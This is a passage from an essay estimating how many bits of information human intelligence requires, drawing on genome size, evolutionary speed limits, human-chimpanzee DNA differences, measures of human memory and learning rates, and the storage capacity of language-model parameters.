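The same distinction helps with an objection to Kurzweil's second argument. He held that the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, repeats one small module about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers replied that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons is unique, and that a brain with identical ones would not work. Skepticblog adds that every copy of a module has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain. Both points can be true without adding much design information, because a rule that depends on a cell's position gives different results in different places, and chance and experience add more variety. Artificial networks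 also need variety, because if all the units in a layer began with identical connections, training would change them all in the same way. Programmers prevent this by starting the connections at random values, which takes one line of code.

Hiesinger's field also provides evidence that brains don't need an exact plan for each cell. He says researchers can kill half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system and the result still looks fine. The remaining cells follow their usual program and fill the space.

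Growth can therefore produce any amount of intricate detail from a short description, but useful detail is much harder to get. The video game *Minecraft* builds an enormous landscape from a single number, called the seed. Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify. The program that generates the landscape is complicated, but it doesn't favour this arrangement, so each seed has roughly one chance in 2^100 of producing it. The player would have to try about 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, seeds. At a billion seeds per second, this would take 40 trillion years.

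Defenders of the genome bound apply this to embryos. Protein folding is hard to simulate, but random DNA makes random proteins, which nearly always fold into useless shapes. The more exactly a protein or a neural connection has to suit its task, the smaller the fraction of DNA sequences that will produce it. Natural selection can improve a design one step at a time instead of trying all the sequences at random, but the finished sequence must still carry the information that sets it apart from the useless ones.

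The seed argument doesn't apply to a process that tests its own results and keeps the better ones, so a short program can produce a strong Go player, and an animal can learn useful things that are not in its genes. Similar learning may begin before birth. Hiesinger describes waves of electrical activity that sweep through parts of the developing brain and change its connections before any signal arrives from the senses, which he calls the brain learning from itself. If he is right, part of what looks like growth is a form of learning, and it can add useful structure under rules that the genes specify.

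Hiesinger also claims in Freie Universität Berlin's *Biology as Model* (2021) that human intelligence requires the whole process of growing and learning in the human brain, and that "There is no shortcut!" This may hold for anyone who wants to reproduce a particular brain, but an engineer only needs some system with the same abilities. By Hiesinger's own account, evolving a network through even a very simple simulation of development takes orders of magnitude more computing power than ordinary deep learning, and he said in 2022 that it had never produced better results. He thought the effort might be worthwhile for systems that go beyond single tasks. But today's language models handle a very wide range of tasks, even though they start from random parameters in a fixed structure that never grows. This is good evidence that at least some general abilities don't require growth.

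### Information for a limited observer

There is a more exact version of the idea that running a simple rule can create information. Finzi and colleagues measure information for an observer with limited computing power. They fix a time limit T and consider only programs that finish within it. Each program P serves as a model of some data X, which means that it gives a probability to every form the data could take. Data with probability P(X) then take log2(1/P(X)) bits to record. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

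|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the forms that X can take. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can find in them. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable.

A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, and a string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either. These measures differ from the classical ones for the output of a pseudorandom number generator, which computers use to stretch a short seed into a long string of random-looking digits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed describe it completely. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of time, the string has close to the maximum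 entropy and almost no epiplexity, so the information that the computation has created for this observer is all noise.

Whether a computation also creates structure depends on the rule. The researchers took rows of 64 cells with random starting colours, applied a cellular automaton 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. They compared three rules, each eight bits long. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which had little structure to learn. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from noise. On Rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and learned a large amount of structure.

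Another experiment with Rule 54 shows why a learner with limited computing power may need a longer description than one with unlimited power. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better. They had probably learned to recognise patterns that travel along the row and collide, and their epiplexity rose at first as they received more computing power. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, most likely because they had found the short rule and now had enough computing power to run it.

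A learner may even need a skill that the process behind the data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from tables that gave the chance of one symbol following another, then hid part of each table from the models. The program that made the sequences only had to look up the chances, but the models learned to work out the missing ones from the sequence so far. The models' epiplexity was higher when they needed both skills than when the whole table or none of it was hidden.

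These results support Hiesinger against anyone who treats the genome's size as the length of the program an engineer must write. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once a learner has the simulator's code. The code only helps, however, if the learner has time to run it. Biologists have the human genome, but nobody can simulate an embryo in enough detail to grow a brain from it. An engineer therefore needs a different program that available computers can run, and it could be much longer than 80 megabytes.

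The seed argument still stands, however. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures structure whether or not the structure is useful. A process that creates a lot of it therefore need not create a useful design. The theory is also less developed than the experiments. Using a standard assumption from cryptography, they prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. They think it is likely that a model sometimes has to be longer than the program that generated its data by more than any fixed amount, but they have not proved this.

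### One learning rule or thousands of mechanisms?

Even if the genome's 80 megabytes translated directly into code, they could hold 80,000 separate mechanisms of a kilobyte each. Some such mechanisms certainly exist. For example, a malnourished mammal spends less energy on keeping warm, and this response depends on connections between particular groups of cells deep in the brain. Some part of the DNA has to specify these connections, because the chemistry of proteins doesn't favour them over countless useless ones, such as a link between hunger and goose bumps.

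Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, believed that the mind's power comes from its many different specialised parts and not from a single perfect principle, a view he set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, took a similar view early in his career. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007) describes intelligence as a complex system of interdependent, specialised processes on five levels, from code and the senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He criticised AI researchers for seeking one simple essence of intelligence, as physicists seek simple laws. Zador's case for innate abilities fits this view.

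The best evidence for a single principle comes from the cortex. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all its areas do basically the same thing and differ mainly in where their inputs come from and their outputs go. If so, one fairly short description could cover most of the cortex, which we use for reasoning and language.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested this idea on ferrets in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). In newborn animals, they removed some of the usual targets of the eye's nerve fibres on one side of the brain and cut off sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex on that side received signals from the eye instead of the ear.

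The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light, using lights that the normal side of the brain processed. Then they showed lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets went to the spout for lights, so they apparently saw the lights rather than heard them. They could also distinguish patterns of stripes through this pathway, but their vision through it was less sharp than normal. In a companion study of similar ferrets, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that cells in the rewired cortex were grouped by the angle of the lines they responded to. Cells in the normal visual cortex are grouped the same way, but in a more orderly pattern.

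This is strong evidence that the input to a piece of cortex does much to determine what it becomes. The blurred vision and untidy map suggest that inborn differences between areas also matter. The experiment compared only two sensory areas, so it doesn't show that either could have taken over planning or language.

Recent counts of cell types suggest that the cortex is fairly uniform compared with the rest of the brain. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad and colleagues found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all eight areas of the human cortex they examined, though the proportions varied a good deal and the main visual area had some specialised cells of its own. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (2023), Siletti and colleagues surveyed about 100 places across the whole brain and sorted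 more than three million cells by gene activity into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. They found that neurons were especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, which lie below the cortex. The totals depend on how finely the researchers divide the cells, and a count of types is only a rough guide to how many bits of DNA a region needs.

Adam Marblestone, head of the research organisation Convergent Research, offered a possible explanation in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that much of the brain's genetic information may specify innate rewards, which determine what an animal wants, fears and pays attention to. Each reward might need its own circuit, because a newborn brain has to recognise food, danger or a friendly face from different crude signals. The cortex's learning rule could then be short, since other parts of the brain would provide the signals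 that direct its learning. The high diversity of cells below the cortex fits this suggestion, because many of the circuits for hunger, fear and body temperature are there.

If Marblestone is right, 80 megabytes greatly overstates the length of the learning rule. But the cell counts also fit Minsky's view, because they don't show which of the many innate circuits intelligence depends on. Someone building a machine mathematician could presumably leave out hunger and the control of body temperature. It is less clear whether they could leave out curiosity or an interest in other people, since these help determine what a child learns.

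## How much could evolution have added between apes and humans?

The estimate of about 80 megabytes covers all of our functional DNA, and most of the brain design in it is much older than our species. Chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, have a very similar genome, and our line split from theirs only about 7 million years ago. If natural selection adds information slowly, whatever makes us better than chimpanzees at language and mathematics should take few bits to specify. Smith assumed that 2% of the human design separates us from unintelligent animals. We could replace that guess with a calculation if we knew the speed limit on evolution, which is the most bits that natural selection can add to a species per generation.

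### Three bits from sixteen offspring

Suppose that each pair of animals has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size. On average, only 2 of the 16 survive to breed. If genes alone decide which ones, selection picks out the best eighth, which takes log2(16/2) = 3 bits of information. Deaths from bad luck add no information, so 3 bits is the maximum per generation. Yudkowsky (2007) uses this example in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and estimates roughly one bit per generation for mammals. He counts that bit once for the whole species, however many families it contains.

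The geneticist Motoo Kimura put forward an earlier version of the idea in 1961, arguing that a species gains at most one bit in the time its population takes to double. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, gives the limit as about log2(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per pair. He says it applies to both sexual and asexual species, but concedes that his proof was not rigorous.

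Worden counts only information that shows up in observable traits. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, and every member of another has blue eyes, the second species has one bit more. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. In the abstract of the 1995 paper, Worden put the limit at typically a few bits per generation for the whole organism, and a small fraction of a bit for any one part.

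In a later chapter, *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, Worden applies this to the brain, where he takes 0.1 bits per generation as the most that selection could have added. At 20 years per generation, our line has had about 350,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzees', which allows 35,000 bits. Worden rounds this up to 5 kilobytes, or about a page of text. Five kilobytes is 40,000 bits, which is about 0.13 bits per generation even over only 300,000 generations.

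The number of offspring limits how much information selection can add to the whole organism, but the brain's share of that information is an assumption. In a postscript, Worden uses a total of about one bit per generation and assigns a tenth of it to the brain "for illustration". If half of all selection had acted on the brain, the same reasoning would give a limit of 22 kilobytes.

Worden's limit also fits poorly with the amount of functional DNA. According to the postscript, animals have had about 100 million generations since brains began to evolve. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 12.5 megabytes to an entire animal, much less than the 80 megabytes of functional DNA. Worden can reply that DNA encodes traits wastefully, and he does call it very inefficient. But the more wasteful the code is, the harder it is to test his limit against real genomes.

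### What Worden infers about language

Worden concludes that language cannot have required a large new organ in the brain and must reuse something that primates already had. A human language faculty has to handle syntax and meaning, and let a child learn any language it grows up with. He thinks it highly unlikely that 5 kilobytes could specify all this from scratch.

Worden's candidate is social intelligence. In one field experiment, researchers played the recorded scream of an infant vervet monkey from a hidden loudspeaker. The infant's mother went to help, and other females looked at her, often before she had reacted. They apparently knew whose infant it was and what mothers usually do. Worden argues that a brain able to represent "Profumo is Shelley's mother" already has much of what it needs to represent the meaning of a sentence.

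Worden (2022), in *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, allows for "a few kilobytes" of new brain design since language began. He proposes that language mainly uses unification, which combines two compatible partial descriptions into one. He also suggests that primates may have relied on unification for millions of years. If so, evolution would have had to enlarge some existing parts of the brain but design few new ones. In his account, this enlargement was driven by the status and mates that people gained by talking well.

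The inference holds only if the speed limit is right and a language faculty built from scratch would take much more than 5 kilobytes. For the second premise, Worden cites the experience of people who have tried to build computational models of language. That experience now seems less decisive, because current language models learn grammar from text without having it written into their code. A short learning rule might therefore explain more of our language ability than he expected, though we may share such a rule with other primates.

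Worden also uses the limit against a rival theory. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) trace human language to merge, an operation that joins two expressions into a larger one and can then be applied to the result. They think it appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden supposes that merge required 24 bits of new design. Any one person would get those bits right by luck with probability 2^-24, and about 10,000 people, or roughly 2^13, were breeding at the time. The chance that one of them did is therefore about 2^-11, or one in 2,000, but his article on sexual selection gives it as one in a hundred billion and dismisses the theory.

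That chance also covers only a single generation. Over 200,000 years there were about 10,000 generations, or about 100 million people. If each person counts as an independent trial, as in Worden's calculation, a 24-bit accident should have happened about six times. A 40-bit accident would still have been very unlikely, at about one chance in 11,000. The argument therefore rules out a large jump but not a small one. Worden objects that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little design for such an important operation. But a small change can have large effects in a brain that already does most of what is needed, and his own theory depends on this.

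### Why sex changes the calculation

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different limit in 1999. In his model, which Worden's postscript describes, a genome is a string of G binary digits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and then the less fit half dies.

If the digits start at random, individuals have G/2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half of the population is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so removing the other half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Each child then receives a random mixture of its parents' digits. This shuffling, called recombination, restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again. For a genome of 10^8 bits, √G is 10,000, so the gain is thousands of bits per generation. MacKay found that the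 population gains about one bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation.

Yudkowsky's attempt to calculate his own bound shows what the older reasoning missed. He asked how much information selection could protect from copying errors, rather than how fast it could add more. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation. He assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death, so one bit of selection per generation could maintain at most about 10^8 useful bases. At two bits each, these would hold 25 megabytes.

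He then wrote a simulation to check the result, and the two didn't match. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a tenth of the mutation rate, a species could maintain a hundred times as much, instead of ten times. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, and each of those deaths removes many mutations at once.

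Watkins derived the same square law mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagined a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies, releasing them, and letting a friend outside read the DNA of one fly. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can store in a genome. With mutation rate u, this maximum is proportional to 1/u² in a simple model of sexual breeding with a large population and a very long genome. For asexual breeding it is only about 1/u, with a small correction for population size. Ponting's estimate of 332 million constrained bases in the human genome also counts against the 25-megabyte bound, since it is more than three times what Yudkowsky's argument allowed.

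### Worden's reply to MacKay

In his postscript, Worden rejects MacKay's model because its fitness is additive, so each good digit helps by the same amount whatever the others are. Real proteins fold in ways that depend on the whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions works only if every enzyme in it does. He therefore thinks fitness is more like a product than a sum, since a single zero makes a product zero. In his view, one wrong detail stops a complex organ from working. He also expects bad variants to vastly outnumber good ones, so that finding a good one takes many generations.

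These are strong objections to the idea that an eye or a brain could evolve from random digits at MacKay's speed. They apply less to a species that already has a working brain and whose members differ slightly in thousands of places. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. Fitness that is a product of many factors also causes little trouble as long as none of them is zero, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of individuals the same. Studies that compare the genomes of many people commonly find that traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects, which is much closer to MacKay's model.

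Worden also works through an example in which a new trait needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The trait evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each adding 2%. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage that group takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, so the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can't think of any way for sex to speed this up.

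One way is for many unrelated traits to spread at the same time. Recombination brings together improvements that arose in different individuals. Kimura, in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, calculated that the number of genes that can improve at once grows with the size of the population. If large mammals can spare a tenth of their reproductive capacity for this, the limit is about 5% of the effective population, or 500 genes in a population of 10,000. Five hundred of Worden's four-bit steps at once would add 2,000 bits in 130 generations, or about 15 bits per generation. That is far below MacKay's rate but well above Worden's limit. This works only if each step is useful without the others, and Worden and MacKay's underlying disagreement is about whether that is true.

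Tyler adds in *No Speed Limit For Evolution* that selection can act on sperm before any animal is born. This would raise Worden's limit only modestly, because the limit is logarithmic. Perfect selection of one sperm in 100 million would add about 27 bits.

### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit that does not assume additive fitness. They define information by comparing evolution with selection to evolution without it. Imagine starting the same species many times under identical conditions. Chance makes the outcomes differ, but selection makes some of them more likely. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information is

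D = Σ ψ(u) log2(ψ(u)/φ(u)),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. If selection completely determines n positions in the DNA, for example, D comes to 2n bits.

This definition helps with another of Worden's objections because it measures how improbable the result would have been without selection. Worden pointed out that MacKay's fitness can take only about G different values, so it could specify only about log2(G) bits about an organism's traits unless a huge number of different organisms happened to be equally fit. A hundred coins can likewise show only 101 different numbers of heads, but a process that always produces 100 heads has supplied 100 bits, because chance would produce that result only once in 2^100 attempts.

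The theorem is

gain in D per generation ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

Here N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring: one in an asexual species, and two in a sexual species if it acts on both. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce, and ⟨C⟩ is its average over the states the population might be in. If a share x_g of the population has genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average, then

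C = Σ x_g w_g log2 w_g.

If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. If only one animal in eight breeds, C is 3 bits, the same as for the families of 16. The older limit was therefore essentially C, counted once for the whole species. But filling the next generation takes kN separate choices of a parent, and each can carry up to C bits. The bound holds for information in the population's mix of genotypes. It also holds for information in traits, the kind Worden prefers, because a species' traits can't contain more information than its DNA, and its DNA can't contain more than the mix of genotypes.

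Earlier models gave stricter limits because they were deterministic, meaning they ignored chance and assumed that every favoured variant takes over. In a population of 100, a new variant that starts as a single copy has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. To make its success certain, selection must allow only its carrier to reproduce. This gains log2(100) = 6.6 bits, but the cost C is also 6.6 bits, so the species gains one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection improves the variant's odds only a little, but it can gain as much as N bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size (100 here). Because weak selection gains very little on any single variant, it must act on a great many at once for a species to add information quickly this way.

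Hledík and colleagues illustrate weak selection with a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 positions in their genomes. Each good variant raised fitness by 1%. At each position, the good variant was only somewhat more common than chance would produce, so the position held less than a tenth of a bit of information. Together, the 1,000 positions held 88 bits, although the variance in relative fitness was only 0.0017. Without recombination, variants on the same genome interfere with one another, and selection maintains less information for the same variance in fitness.

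For our ancestors, N = 10,000 is a reasonable round number, because genetic estimates put the breeding population near that level for most of the last 2 million years. Take k = 2 and suppose that the variance V in relative fitness was 0.1. When selection is weak, C ≈ V/(2 ln 2), or about 0.07 bits. The limit is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.072 ≈ 1,400 bits per generation.

Over 350,000 generations this allows about 60 megabytes, some 12,000 times Worden's 5 kilobytes.

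His figure is therefore not a proven upper limit, but it could still be about right as an estimate, because the theorem gives only a maximum and real evolution may stay far below it. Much of the variation in fitness goes into removing new harmful mutations, which adds no information. Some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 could in principle fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations, with only 0.03 bits of selection per generation, but they think it unlikely that this happened. After his own bound failed, Yudkowsky similarly argued that we don't see species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

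### What the two genomes show

In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Michael Nielsen estimated the difference between humans and chimpanzees directly from their DNA. An early comparison found that they differ at roughly 125 million of about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 250 million bits, or 31 megabytes. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumed half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, equal to about 25 million words of English or 30 copies of the King James Bible, and about 3,000 times as much as Worden allows.

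Nielsen counted every difference, though, while Worden counted only what selection had added to observable traits. Many mutations spread by luck and do nothing. *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* notes that nobody knows how, or even whether, most genetic changes affect the organism. The complete ape genomes of 2025 raise the number of differences because they include long repetitive stretches that earlier versions lacked, but they don't show which differences matter.

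We can roughly correct for this by counting only the functional part of the genome. If Ponting's 11.6% of the differences lie in functional DNA, they hold 29 million bits. About half of those changes should have happened in our own line, which leaves 1.8 megabytes for the whole body, or about 40 bits per generation. This is probably too high, because selection removes many changes from functional DNA and some of those that remain have no effect, though it also leaves out DNA that became useful only in humans. If half of the 1.8 megabytes concerns the brain, the human addition is a little under a megabyte. If only a small fraction of the changes matter, it could be as little as Worden's few kilobytes. We can't tell from the genomes alone where in that range it lies.

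In the 1970s, the geneticist Mary-Claire King found that human and chimpanzee proteins are virtually indistinguishable, according to the Allen Institute. *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates* reports that the proteins made in the human brain have probably evolved more slowly than those of our relatives, while the activity of the genes has changed faster. Much of the difference between apes and humans therefore seems to lie in when, where and how strongly the same genes act.

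Human accelerated regions are short stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human lineage, and many seem to control genes. One, HARE5, differs from the chimpanzee version by only 16 letters. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Only a few genes separate human and animal intelligence* describes how J. Lomax Boyd of Duke University and colleagues put both versions into mice. In the embryos, the human version became active slightly earlier, and its activity was stronger and covered more of the developing brain. According to the headline of the original article, the mice had bigger brains. Gadye (2025), in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, reports that chimpanzee nerve cells in dishes grew only one or two neurites, the fibres that connect nerve cells, but grew extra ones when researchers added human accelerated regions.

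The 16 changes in HARE5 fit into about 70 bytes. Each takes about 32 bits to locate among the genome's 3 billion positions, and less than 2 more to choose one of the three other letters. Both experiments show that a few dozen bytes can alter how a brain grows when the machinery for growing one is already in place, but neither shows that the animals or cells became more intelligent.

### Cheap for a builder who has an ape brain

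The kilobyte figures measure the information needed to specify a human brain given an ape's brain design. Part of that information may be instructions to grow more of what the ape already has, and such instructions are short however large the growth. Worden himself thinks that our brains have more circuits than a chimpanzee's but few circuits of a different kind.

The larger brain needs a lot of food, however. Worden's article on sexual selection puts its share at about 20% of what we eat and says that roughly half of this requirement arose in the last million years. A change that takes only a few bytes to specify can therefore require a tenth of an animal's food.

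How much this helps an engineer depends on where the important principles are. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting ones lie in the DNA that separates us from chimpanzees, though he admits that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers too and that our brains might be only a minor upgrade. If Worden is right, most of what makes human thought possible is in the design we share with chimpanzees. His rough limit for that design is 10 million bits, nearly 300 times the 35,000 he allows for the human addition, and evolution took about 100 million generations to produce that design. An engineer without an ape brain to start from would first have to build an equivalent.

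## How much information does the learned part of intelligence need?

The figures so far concern what a person is born with. A newborn can't speak, count or play chess, so an engineer with the full design of a human brain would still have to supply everything people learn. Turing guessed that a machine would need about 10^9 binary digits to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he expected most of them to come from teaching. Thirty-six years later, a researcher at Bell Communications Research measured how fast people take in information and got about the same number.

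### What an adult remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information a normal adult has kept from experience. In the experiments he used, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory raised the score. Landauer often compared these scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to account for lucky and educated guesses.

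In one experiment, people had to fill in words missing from a passage. Smith reports that those who had never seen the passage got 48% right, and those who had read it once got 63%. Landauer estimated the gain as log2(63/48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits per second at their reading speed. The figure for pictures was 2.3 bits per second. Merkle gives the result as very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

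Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds, so two bits per second would add up to 3 × 10^9 bits if people forgot nothing. Landauer's rough estimate was that they lose about a billionth of what they know every second. With an intake of r bits per second, a loss rate of λ and a waking life of T seconds, a person ends up with

(r/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) bits.

For r = 2 and λ = 10^−9, this is 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or about 190 megabytes. At these rates, nobody could hold more than 2 × 10^9 bits, however long they lived.

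Smith thinks the true figure is closer to 10^10, because the share of words that people guess correctly is a poor measure of information. If half the missing words are obvious and each of the others could equally well be any of 64 words, people will guess about half of all the missing words correctly. Landauer would count that as one bit per word, but the average is three. Smith rescaled the reading result using experiments in which people bet money on the next letter of a text, and got 4.5 to 6 bits per second.

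More seriously for anyone who wants to build a mind from it, Landauer's figure leaves out much of what people learn. Merkle points out that it doesn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle. It is also a conditional measure, since the 0.4 bits per word is what people who already knew English gained from one reading. L. Hunter criticised the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer conceded a good deal in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

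### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured the information in what people do rather than in what they remember. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

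Finger movements might limit the rate, so they also looked at tasks in which people mainly take in information. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes at 5 bits per second. Reading, speech and object recognition are higher, at roughly 30 to 50 bits per second. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts an older result that also suggests a steady rate within a single kind of task. In 1952 Hick found that the time people need to choose among options grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

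The senses deliver far more information than people use. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister calculate that people use about one of every hundred million bits that arrive.

They also use the rate to calculate a limit on learning. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. The brain's 10^14 synapses, at 5 bits each, could hold 5 × 10^14 bits, about 16,000 times as much.

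The best-known apparent exception is "Elizabeth", a teacher who seemed able to memorise a picture of random dots shown to one eye and later combine it in her mind with a second picture shown to the other. Smith calculates that a lifetime of such images could take up 10^13 bits. But Smith notes that Elizabeth could have passed the tests by remembering only 1% of the dots, and Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no supporting studies have appeared since.

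The number has drawn criticism for what it excludes. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei says that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, says the measure captures only high-level choices. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, while trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share so much. Jiang adds that it is still unknown whether the brain contains a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

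The main objection to this estimate of how much people learn is that the brain may store things it never consciously notices. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adjusted to a world in which lines covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, which amounts to only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the range of line orientations is one simple statistic of the visual world, and learning what cups, faces and handwriting look like must take more. A brain could learn such things without reporting them by constantly predicting what it was about to see and correcting its errors, as language models do with text. The 3 × 10^10 bits are therefore a good upper limit on what a person could deliberately memorise, but they have not been proven to be a limit on everything a person learns.

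### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers can measure a model's storage more directly, because they can choose exactly what it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Together with a choice of two pronouns, one person's details take

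log2(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits,

and the name adds a few more. They wrote the details out as short biographies in varied wording, trained models of many sizes on them from scratch, and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to be as accurate as it was.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across widely differing sizes and shapes. Reaching that level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions about the people in the training sentences, so they had not just memorized the text. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language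 textbooks.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings of symbols, which have no patterns to learn. They measured how much of a string was memorised by how many fewer bits it took to write the string down with the model than without it. As they added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored none of the training data.

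*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small models memorising random labels. Estimates of how much there is to know vary even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters with 100 rounds of training.

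At the measured 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 500 million parameters to hold a lifetime of human memories, which Landauer estimated at 10^9 bits. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about half a gigabyte.

| Estimate of what a person learns | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10^9 | 500 million | 280 million |
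| Smith's correction | 10^10 | 5 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Ceiling from Zheng and Meister's rate | 3 × 10^10 | 15 billion | 8.3 billion |

These models are small by current standards, but the table compares only storage. Allen-Zhu and Li's data on 20 million invented people also contain about 10^9 bits, so a model with 500 million parameters could store as many bits as Landauer estimated for an adult and still hold only facts about invented people, such as where they went to university. The table also leaves out the inborn design that lets a person use memories, and skills that nobody has measured in bits. It also assumes ideal training. Landauer's readers saw their passage once, while the models needed a thousand exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared only 100 times and seven-eighths of the training text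 was junk.

### Can a model keep the skill and drop the facts?

A skill can have a much shorter description than the facts it produces. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of up to 11 bits each. The rule for addition fits into a few hundred bits, and a model that has learned it can compute any of these sums without storing the table.

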